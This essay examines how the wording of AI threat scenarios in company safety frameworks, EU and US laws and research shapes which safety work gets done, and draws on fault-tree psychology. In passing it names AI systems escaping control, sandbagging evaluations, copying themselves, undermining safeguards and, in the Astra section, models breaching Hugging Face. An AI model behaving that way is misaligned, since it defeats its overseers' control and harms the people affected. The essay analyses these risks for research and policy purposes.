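# How the wording of AI threat scenarios steers which safety research gets done

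## What does the wording of a threat scenario decide?

AI developers and lawmakers often describe the dangers of AI as scenarios, such as a terrorist getting help with a weapon, a hacker automating an attack on a power grid, or a model escaping its operators' control. Companies build tests around these scenarios, and governments write them into codes and laws, so their wording can influence AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Critics worry that precise wording draws effort towards dangers with a clear culprit and a clear moment of harm, and away from those that are slow, spread out or not yet imagined, while defenders reply that a vaguely described danger can't be tested.

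A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and to whom. A threat scenario is one specific story within a threat model, with its actor, means, steps and outcome stated. "Criminals could use AI against hospitals" is a rough threat model. "A gang of five uses an AI coding agent to lock a regional hospital's records over one weekend" is a scenario. A scenario's writer can specify up to six things: the actor, the means, the route from the first step to the harm, the target, the size of the harm and the timescale. Writers often specify only some of these.

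The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code for developers of the most advanced AI models, requires developers who sign to plan to protect their models from outside attackers who are not states. Its glossary describes such attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the company. This wording specifies the actor, means, target and timescale, but not the route. A company could hire ten such people to see whether they get in, but if they failed, it would learn little about an attacker with a hundred people and several years.

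### From computer security to AI safety

The vocabulary of threat scenarios comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *threat modeling* as risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system or piece of data. It defines a *threat scenario* as "a set of discrete threat events", tied to one or more sources and "partially ordered in time". A *threat source* can be an attacker or a situation that triggers a weakness by accident. A slow decline fits the definition of a threat scenario poorly because it may have no discrete events to put in order.

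Machine-learning researchers adopted the term "threat model" for work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked anyone proposing a defence to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argued that without a threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. For images, researchers usually limit how much the adversary can change the original. An altered image x′ counts as an attack on the original x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how different the two images are and ε is a small number that the researcher picks. Researchers can then define robustness as the model's worst loss within that distance, averaged over images, a quantity they could in principle compute.

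They also gave a practical reason to imagine an adversary. Suppose a system fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but someone trying to cause it may find it quickly.

This exactness has a drawback, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that is small on a different measure does not count as breaking it, though they still called such a finding important and useful. They also conceded that the distance-based threat model fits real threats poorly, but argued that a system that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail realistic ones. That inference works because an attacker who is free to do anything can also make small changes, but passing the narrow test does not show that a system would pass realistic ones.

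A popular threat model may not resemble a real threat. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) treats realism as a separate question, because the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may not exist. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often repeat the story of an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread road signs, although real attackers may have little financial motive to do that.

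Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, broadened the term further. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, split a threat model into a development model (how people come to build very powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI leads to catastrophe). The choice of threat model changes the research. If the feared system maximises a single fixed quantity, Shah's candidate remedies include milder forms of optimisation. If it is a neural network that keeps its skills but stops pursuing its intended goal when the world changes, the remedies include interpretability (studying what a network has learned internally) and training on cases chosen to expose the fault.

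By 2022 Google DeepMind's safety team was openly using threat models to choose projects. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, the team judged published accounts of AI catastrophe by how well they helped to generate and rank alignment research. In the companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, it sorted them in a table by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. Most involved a single AI system seeking power. Two cells, both for catastrophes that arise from many interacting systems, held only question marks, and the team said it had not analysed those cases much. Sorting precise threat models made this gap visible. The team kept its own preferred threat model fairly loose, arguing that too much detail distracts from the essentials and is more likely to be wrong.

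### One outbreak, worded three ways

Take the worry that AI could contribute to a deadly outbreak. Somebody could word it as any of these:

- A person with no laboratory training uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen.
- A developer releases a model whose biological skill is above a stated level.
- Over ten years, AI speeds up risky biology while laboratory safeguards and public health defences weaken, until an outbreak that authorities would once have contained gets away from them.

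The obvious study for the novice scenario is a human uplift study. Researchers recruit people without training, give half of them the chatbot and half only the ordinary internet, and compare how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in task. The gap between the groups is evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The scenario practically designs the study. "No laboratory training" settles whom to recruit, "chatbot" settles what to give them, and "known" means that a yardstick for success exists. The same words make other questions look irrelevant: whether a trained virologist gains more than any novice, whether specialised design software matters more than chatbots, whether a legitimate laboratory has an accident. (The Commission's own wording is wider. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and greater potential impact as well as lower barriers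 to entry.)

If a threat scenario specifies a skill level instead of an actor, the study becomes a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. If passing that level triggers further safeguards, the level is a capability threshold. The Commission's code has developers set risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the tiers must be measurable. This wording is more precise about the model than the novice scenario, but it leaves open who uses the model. It therefore covers experts, state laboratories and even routes that nobody has thought of, provided that those routes depend on the skill being tested. It leaves out everything around the model, such as who has access, whether suppliers check their customers, and whether a good test score carries over to laboratory work.

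When a scenario describes safeguards weakening slowly, there is no single model to test. A researcher would instead track accident reports, inspection rates, vaccine uptake and the time health agencies take to notice an outbreak, over years and preferably across countries that adopted AI at different speeds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, describes two mechanisms that fit this scenario. AI could speed up biotechnology that then reaches bad actors, and cheap misinformation could make it harder to coordinate a response to a crisis. The post cites Covid-19 as a precedent, because a lack of sources that both US parties trusted plausibly increased vaccine and mask hesitancy. That evidence shows only a plausible link, and it would be very hard to separate AI's contribution from the effects of budget cuts or ordinary politics. A benchmark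 score seems irrelevant under this wording, because the trend would continue even if any one developer withdrew its model.

All three could describe the same outbreak, in which a novice gets help from a highly skilled model, a supplier fails to check the order, and an understaffed health agency notices a month late. The wording determines which part of that sequence researchers study, and a reassuring result about one part is weak evidence about the others. *Physical AI* (2026) states a similar rule for research on AI in robots and vehicles, where attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models.

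### Diffuse risks and unknown failure routes

The weakening of safeguards is an example of diffuse risk, meaning harm that builds up from many small causes and can't be traced to a single actor, event or moment. Two earlier ideas are similar to diffuse risk.

The older of the two is structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts mostly sorted AI dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which may have helped to bring on the war (historians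 still argue about how much), even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. If changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, the cause is structural.

Structural causes do not always produce diffuse harm, because diffuseness depends on how the harm itself occurs. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. These causes were structural, but the harm fell on one person at a specific time and place. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accordingly treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, which makes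 it odd to ask what share of AI risk is "structural".

Some researchers use "structural" to name a category of harm, and how they define it can determine what they study. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the term to harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes extend over a long enough period that people could, in principle, counteract them. The report leaves these harms out of its scope on the grounds that they are complex, may need broad political discussion and are unlikely to have a single technical solution. That division of labour is reasonable as long as another group takes up the work.

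*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) extends the idea to the collapse of civilisation. On the usual "decisive" view, an extremely capable AI causes catastrophe abruptly. On the "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have left institutions too weak to cope when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. A related worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles.

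That story has a date, a sequence and a trigger, so a diffuse risk can have a detailed scenario. Deciding what to measure is harder. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, since it points towards monitoring for critical thresholds and early warning signs. But the objection has force for now, because Kasirzadeh accepts that this monitoring needs a good deal of development and leaves setting the thresholds to other work.

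An unknown failure route is a way for things to go wrong that nobody had described when plans were made. It can be sudden and have an obvious culprit. Carlini and colleagues describe a small-scale example of something close to this. Some defences disrupted the gradients, the signals that standard attacks follow to find a damaging change, so those attacks failed. Other researchers then got the information they needed by querying the model or using a different measure of error. The defences had stopped the attacks their designers tried without making the model safer. The Commission's code partly addresses this problem because it calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as tests of specific scenarios.

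### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that work on one danger reduces the money, people or attention that another would otherwise have had. Identifying it depends mostly on estimating what the other danger would have received. For example, a funder might spend $10 million on AI-assisted bioweapons and $10 million on slow institutional decline, and a year later spend $30 million and $10 million. Decline's share of the budget has fallen from half to a quarter. If decline would have received $15 million had nobody written the bioweapon scenario, crowding out cost it $5 million. If it would have received $10 million anyway, bioweapons funding grew without reducing funding for decline. If it would have received only $6 million, because the bioweapon scenario was what got the funder interested in AI, the scenario increased decline's funding by $4 million.

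Funding decisions leave the best records. It would be persuasive evidence of displacement if a funder with a fixed budget adopted a named priority and then rejected proposals on other dangers that it would have accepted under its earlier standards, while similar funders without the priority kept paying for such work. New money that lawmakers would not have approved for any other purpose does not displace other research.

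Whether hiring for a named topic crowds out work on diffuse risks depends partly on where the new researchers come from. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that a focus on misuse leads to experts from fields such as biotechnology and a focus on accidents leads to machine-learning engineers, while structural questions need social scientists and historians. A virologist who starts testing chatbots probably wouldn't have studied institutional decline otherwise. To show crowding out, one would need career records showing that researchers left work on diffuse risks, or that students who had planned to enter it went elsewhere, at a higher rate than in comparable fields where no one was hiring for a named topic.

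Attention is limited, since a parliamentary hearing lasts only so many hours, but it is harder to trace. Counts of mentions give only shares, which have the same flaw as the funder's percentages. An experiment could do better by randomly assigning people to see either a named list of dangers or an open question, then comparing which dangers each group thinks of. Even a clear result would not show whether people go on overlooking dangers that weren't on the list, or whether this ever affects a budget.

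Zwetsloot and Dafoe make no comparison of this kind, and neither does Kasirzadeh, who calls for a "rebalancing of safety research priorities". They argue from examples and from how catastrophes could unfold. The effect of wording is hard to measure because one event can prompt both the scenario and the spending. For example, an anthrax attack would probably increase funding for anthrax research however officials worded the threat. The most informative cases would be threats that caused similar alarm but were worded differently.

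## How do AI safety frameworks word their threat scenarios?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for finding, testing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two in late 2023, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers also have broader risk policies, but a company usually commits to holding back a model that is too dangerous in its framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight had conditions for halting development.

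Holding back a model is expensive, so companies limit which risks can lead to it. An entry test is the set of conditions a risk must meet before a framework or law covers it. A risk that fails the test may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but it does not affect whether a model is released.

### From a worry to a safeguard

The Forum describes two ways for analysts to examine a worry such as AI making cyberattacks worse. They can start with a disaster, such as an attack that crashes the financial markets, and ask how a model might help cause it, or they can start with what models can do and project how somebody might misuse that. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and look at the history of similar technologies. They then produce a detailed threat scenario that lists the attacker's tasks, the model abilities that would help with them and the other tools the attacker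 would need.

The company then picks capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it can run whole operations by itself against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

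Neither threshold now depends on who is using the model, but OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons still do. A model reaches High in that category if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Help to an expert counts only at the Critical level, which covers highly dangerous new threats.

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a score it has chosen in advance as a warning sign. If a model reaches that score, the company may follow up by having experts try to misuse the model or by running laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee decides whether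 the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. On 7 August, before the model's release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The extended monitoring required computing power equal to roughly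 20% of that being monitored. In September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

A sentence written in 2025 seems to have redirected a great deal of money and staff time sixteen months later. How much is hard to say, because OpenAI was also reacting to an incident in July, when its own models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The safeguards were broader than the scenario that prompted them. The new monitoring looks for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the model's assigned task, so it might catch problems that no cyber scenario describes.

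OpenAI decided that the framework was too narrow for what it was now seeing. In the August announcement it called for a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the old thresholds.

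### Getting into a framework

The Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger, and isn't just a substitute for something like a search engine that would work about as well.
- Severity and scale: the harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible pathway to extreme harm, which may still be an unlikely one.
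- Speed or irreversibility: once something triggers the harm, it could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, typically without adequate warning.

It describes an emerging consensus on three domains with these features. The first two are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The third is autonomous behaviour, where an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what people want, or speeds up AI research so much that oversight can't keep pace. Every member's framework covers at least two of these domains.

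OpenAI has a stricter version, based partly on Meta's framework. A risk must meet five criteria to become a "Tracked Category", the kind with thresholds. It must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. It must also be measurable and severe. It must be "net new", meaning that existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) could not produce the same outcome at that scale or cost. Finally, its harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

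OpenAI's speed criterion can include slow dangers, because it covers harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable". The outbreak that follows ten years of weakening safeguards would count as irremediable if the damage were beyond repair by the time anyone noticed. It would also be severe, and one can describe a plausible pathway to it. The "net new" criterion is harder to meet, because safeguards can decay without any AI. Measurability is the clearest obstacle. OpenAI needs an evaluation of the model that closely tracks the potential for harm, and no test score for a single model tracks the condition of a country's health agencies. The novice with a chatbot, by contrast, meets all five criteria without much argument.

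Requiring risks to be measurable can also exclude sudden, catastrophic ones. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the group of risks it tracks, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It did not argue that the harm would be too small or too gradual.

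OpenAI put nuclear weapons in a second group, "Research Categories", for dangers that fail the test but might pass it later. The other four in the group are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in evaluations, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, and a model undermining its own safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and measurements for all five. This bears on the charge of steering, because the company has committed research effort to dangers it admits it can't yet measure well. Still, all five concern what a model can do or tends to do, and none is a harm that accumulates across a society. OpenAI removed persuasion, which comes closest to such a harm, from the framework in the same revision.

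The plausibility criterion poses a more basic problem for unknown failure routes, since nobody can identify a causal pathway that nobody has thought of. Capability thresholds still cover some of these routes. OpenAI's 2023 framework went further and, as OpenAI described it, included a process for finding unknown risks. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues for treating unknown unknowns as a separate threat category, without having to identify them first. The idea is attractive, but it's unclear what score on what test would put a model over the threshold.

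The Forum reports that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from fields outside the current domains. It suggests judging any risks they find by the same four features, so a company could discover a slow, cumulative harm this way and still leave it out of its framework.

### Four companies' wording

The table compares the wording of OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's framework of 2025.

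| Company and version | Actor | Route | Harm level | Timescale | Unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026) | Novices and experts for biological and chemical weapons; unspecified for cyberattacks; the AI system for self-improvement | Known or new weapons; automated cyberattacks; AI speeding up AI research | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or beyond remedy | Research Categories; periodic review |
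| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams; AI systems themselves | Known or new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Existential threats or destabilised global systems; for new weapons, an event like Covid-19 or worse | None for weapons; sabotage may lead to a *later* catastrophe | The listed threat models are a minimum |
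| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025, updated April 2026) | Actors with low to medium resources for weapons; AI systems themselves | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | "Severe", without a figure | None for misuse | A risk identification stage |
| Meta (2025) | Low-, moderate- or high-skilled attackers, depending on the weapon | Listed cyber, chemical and biological scenarios | Catastrophic outcomes | Immediate or beyond remedy | Threat modelling to find new outcomes |

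Meta's approach differs most in structure. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, writes threat scenarios that lead to them, and then identifies the abilities essential to each scenario. The Forum's example of such an ability is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. Meta's thresholds stay tied to their scenarios, whereas OpenAI's written threshold for its cyber category omits much of the scenario behind it.

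Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and one of its four thresholds barely resembles a scenario. That threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI that dramatically accelerates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. It doesn't require anyone to carry out an attack. By the standards of these documents, that is close to a structural risk, so a framework can evidently include one.

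Anthropic describes a broad danger, but for now its evaluations cover only AI research. This is partly because AI research could accelerate all the other dangers, and partly because the field is "more tractable to assess" than the rest. I would give this example more weight than most arguments about steering because the company states its reasons itself, although the example concerns only one threshold at one firm.

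The same threshold has been hard to word precisely. Anthropic's February 2026 text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant the rate of progress (Anthropic, 2026). The difference is large. If progress in a normal year amounts to three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and double the rate means 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July Anthropic revised the wording again to specify that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed without AI's help, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

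Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These call for assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but below critical, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new levels catch known dangers earlier but don't extend the framework to new kinds of danger.

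### What the laws cover

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The laws are worded differently from the frameworks, and the differences matter for diffuse risk.

| Law or code | Actor | Route | Harm level | Timescale | Unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | Attackers, people who cause accidents, or the model itself | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Significant effects that can spread at scale; no casualty figure | None required | Developers who sign must look for others |
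| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | People who get expert-level weapons help, or the model itself | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident | None in the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | A single incident | None in the definition |

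The EU code has the broadest criteria of the three for including a risk. Developers assess the four named risks for every model the code covers, then search for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code lists high speed and irreversibility as features that contribute to a systemic risk, but it doesn't require them, so a slow danger can qualify. METR's sample *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), which shows how a company might write this up, assesses the four categories and then identifies any further risks "specific to the model's capabilities". That wording could miss a harm that comes from millions of people using many ordinary models, because the harm may not be specific to any one model's capabilities.

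California's definition is much tighter, with a $1 billion damage threshold that applies to a single incident. Suppose unsupervised AI agents steal $2,000 from each of a million people over three years. Theft is one of the crimes the law lists, and the losses total $2 billion. If one runaway system committed all the thefts, a court might well treat them as a single incident. If thousands of separate agents acted independently, no incident would come near $1 billion, even though the victims would lose just as much. New York's legislators first passed a version with a higher casualty threshold (100 deaths or serious injuries) and no single-incident wording, but later amendments brought the act close to California's.

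The legal thresholds for harm are also far lower than the companies' own. California's is $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's is at least $100 billion. OpenAI now keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy the California law and the EU code. It uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and covers manipulation and loss of control because the EU code names them. But OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory, so a legal list can bring a danger into a company's framework well before anyone knows how to test for it.

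### Why developers keep frameworks narrow

The main argument for limiting frameworks to the most severe harms is proportionality. A framework can stop a company from releasing or even training a model, and the Forum thinks such measures make sense only for harms so large, fast or permanent that reacting afterwards would be too late. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage rules and societal impacts research for other concerns. The Forum also says that governments broadly agree about dangers like weapons of mass destruction, while views of other AI harms vary with culture.

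There is also a practical argument about measurement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out by comparing kinds of threshold. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. A limit on risk itself, like the one aviation regulators set on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, would be the fairest to diffuse dangers and unknown routes to harm, since a death counts the same however it comes about. But AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's decades of crash data. Developers adopted capability thresholds as a compromise, and the Forum accepts that these can miss how people use a system after its release.

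These reasons justify a narrow list of dangers that can halt a model, since few people would want a company to stop training because of an unmeasured worry about institutional decline. They are weaker reasons for a narrow list of dangers to *study*, because a company can study a danger without halting anything, as OpenAI's Research Categories show. The other policies that companies point to usually have no equivalent of a threshold for slow harms, where a bad result forces a decision.

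A framework that covers few threats can still test for them flexibly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, because they might miss emerging risks, and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its current policy, it also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it considered them too rigid. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

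### How small risks add up

Nearly all of these entry tests use marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of "existing tools". This is sensible, since there is little point in withholding a model that only provides information people could find in a library. But if "existing tools" includes last month's models, each release raises the baseline for the next one. The Forum calls the result "risk creep".

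Suppose companies must add safeguards only when a release raises the risk of some disaster by 10% or more, and that eight releases in a row each raise it by 5%. None reaches the threshold. Together they multiply the original risk by

1.05 × 1.05 × … (eight times) = 1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48,

an increase of about 48%. If each of the eight came from a different company, every one of them could truthfully report that it had added only 5%. Risk creep is thus a diffuse risk that the marginal-risk test itself can produce.

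The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack to within 5%. The sum also assumes that each model adds something new. If the eighth chatbot gives the same help to the same people as the seventh, it may add almost nothing. Better defences could also lower the total. But the pattern holds for any small increases that do compound.

A fixed baseline would stop small increases from building up unchecked. If two releases each add 5%, the second brings the total increase to 10.25% (1.05² = 1.1025), just over the 10% threshold. That seems unfair to the second company, which added no more than the first but has to pay for safeguards alone. If it refuses, or a competitor ignores the rule, the cautious firm falls behind and the world may be no safer. The Forum raises this objection, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 2026 rewrite, which separates what the company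 will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Companies measure risk against different baselines. In the Forum's mid-2025 survey, Meta compared its models with everything already available, including other companies' frontier models, which leaves the most room for the baseline to creep upward. Microsoft and Amazon also compared theirs with existing tools. OpenAI fixes its biological comparison at the tools of 2021, but may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. It must then announce this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully" increase overall risk. That last condition is a marginal test, so a series of small relaxations could pass it.

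Anthropic measures how much a model helps with new biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In its regular risk reports, it must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution is small. When a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Under these rules, a reader could see the 48%, but Anthropic could still go ahead with the ninth release.

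## Do people notice what a list of dangers leaves out?

A company whose safety framework lists three or four dangers might still keep in mind the ones it leaves out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do this with more ordinary lists, often using fault trees, which are diagrams that start from a failure and branch into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system such as a nuclear reactor is to fail. Whoever draws the tree has to choose which causes to include.

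### The car that wouldn't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students why cars fail to start. They described the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Students imagined 100 trips that started at least a minute late because the car wouldn't start, and divided the 100 among the causes on a chart. The full chart named six causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh line was labeled "all other problems". Two other groups got charts with three of the six causes missing. The instructions warned all the students that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

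One of the short charts left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full chart had given those three causes a combined share of .39 and "all other problems" a share of .078. If the students with the short chart had allowed for what was missing, they would have put about .468 under "all other problems", but they only doubled its share to roughly .16. The other .31, about four-fifths of the missing causes' share, went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still on the chart.

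The chart changed people's answers, but nobody compared those answers with breakdown records, so we can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth.

In a second study the researchers got the same result, and also found that people with a short chart thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This is arguably the more worrying finding for anyone who writes lists of dangers, because a list that only exaggerated one danger at another's expense could still leave people with a sensible view of the total.

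Slovic and colleagues then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been. Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, so ignorance can't explain the result.

### Why the missing causes don't come back

Slovic and colleagues blamed availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who read "ignition" think of particular faults, but very few come to mind when they read "all other problems."

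*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation against two others. One was ambiguity. With the ignition branch gone, people might count a bad electrical connection as a battery problem. The other was credibility. People might assume that whoever drew the chart had included the important causes, which would be reasonable if experts drew it.

The researchers varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed people thinking of causes and sorting causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and unavoidable ambiguity in a chart made it worse. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible chart would contain, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. This rules out the most charitable reading of the 1978 result, at least in the laboratory. Readers of a company's safety framework may have better reason to trust its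 authors than these participants had to trust a cover story.

Availability may also lead people to underrate slow dangers even when they are on the list. Slovic and colleagues describe earlier studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate unspectacular ones that kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. They made these errors even though every cause was named, so adding "institutional decline" to a list of AI dangers may not be enough to get it the weight it deserves.

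Newspapers had similar biases. The two that Slovic and another researcher examined ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The number of deaths a paper reported from each cause correlated at about .70 with people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues interpreted this correlation cautiously, because editors may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them.

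### Experts, and asking for more causes

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tested managers in 1988 and found the same kind of bias in their professional judgment. They also studied an obvious remedy, having people come up with more causes themselves before they estimate.

This remedy can backfire when people have to think of many reasons. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found that people asked for more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left to find. In two further experiments, this feeling influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

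Ofir also found that expertise helped more than the mechanics' results would suggest. People with more knowledge still failed to adjust completely for missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people with less. The two findings are compatible if knowledge reduces the bias but never removes it. In that case, asking specialists at a workshop for unlisted dangers probably works better than asking members of the public for twenty, since they might give up at six and leave feeling reassured.

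### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for results like these. They started from the idea that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

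P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now divide A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, that don't overlap and together cover all of A. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

So mentioning the parts of a danger should leave its support the same or raise it, and judging each part separately and adding the results may raise it further. Brenner and Koehler, who extended the theory, call this step "unpacking".

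Suppose a hospital loses its patient records, and somebody has to judge whether an attack was the cause. If "an attack" has a support of 2 and "something else" has 6, the judged probability of an attack is 2/(2 + 6) = 25%. Rewording "an attack" as "an attack by a criminal gang, a foreign state, a disgruntled employee or anybody else" might raise its support to 3. The judged probability would then be 3/(3 + 6), or about 33%, although nothing about the hospital has changed. If "something else" is also unpacked, into "a software fault, a power cut, a flood, a staff mistake or anything else", its support might rise from 6 to 9, which would bring the judged probability back to 3/(3 + 9) = 25%.

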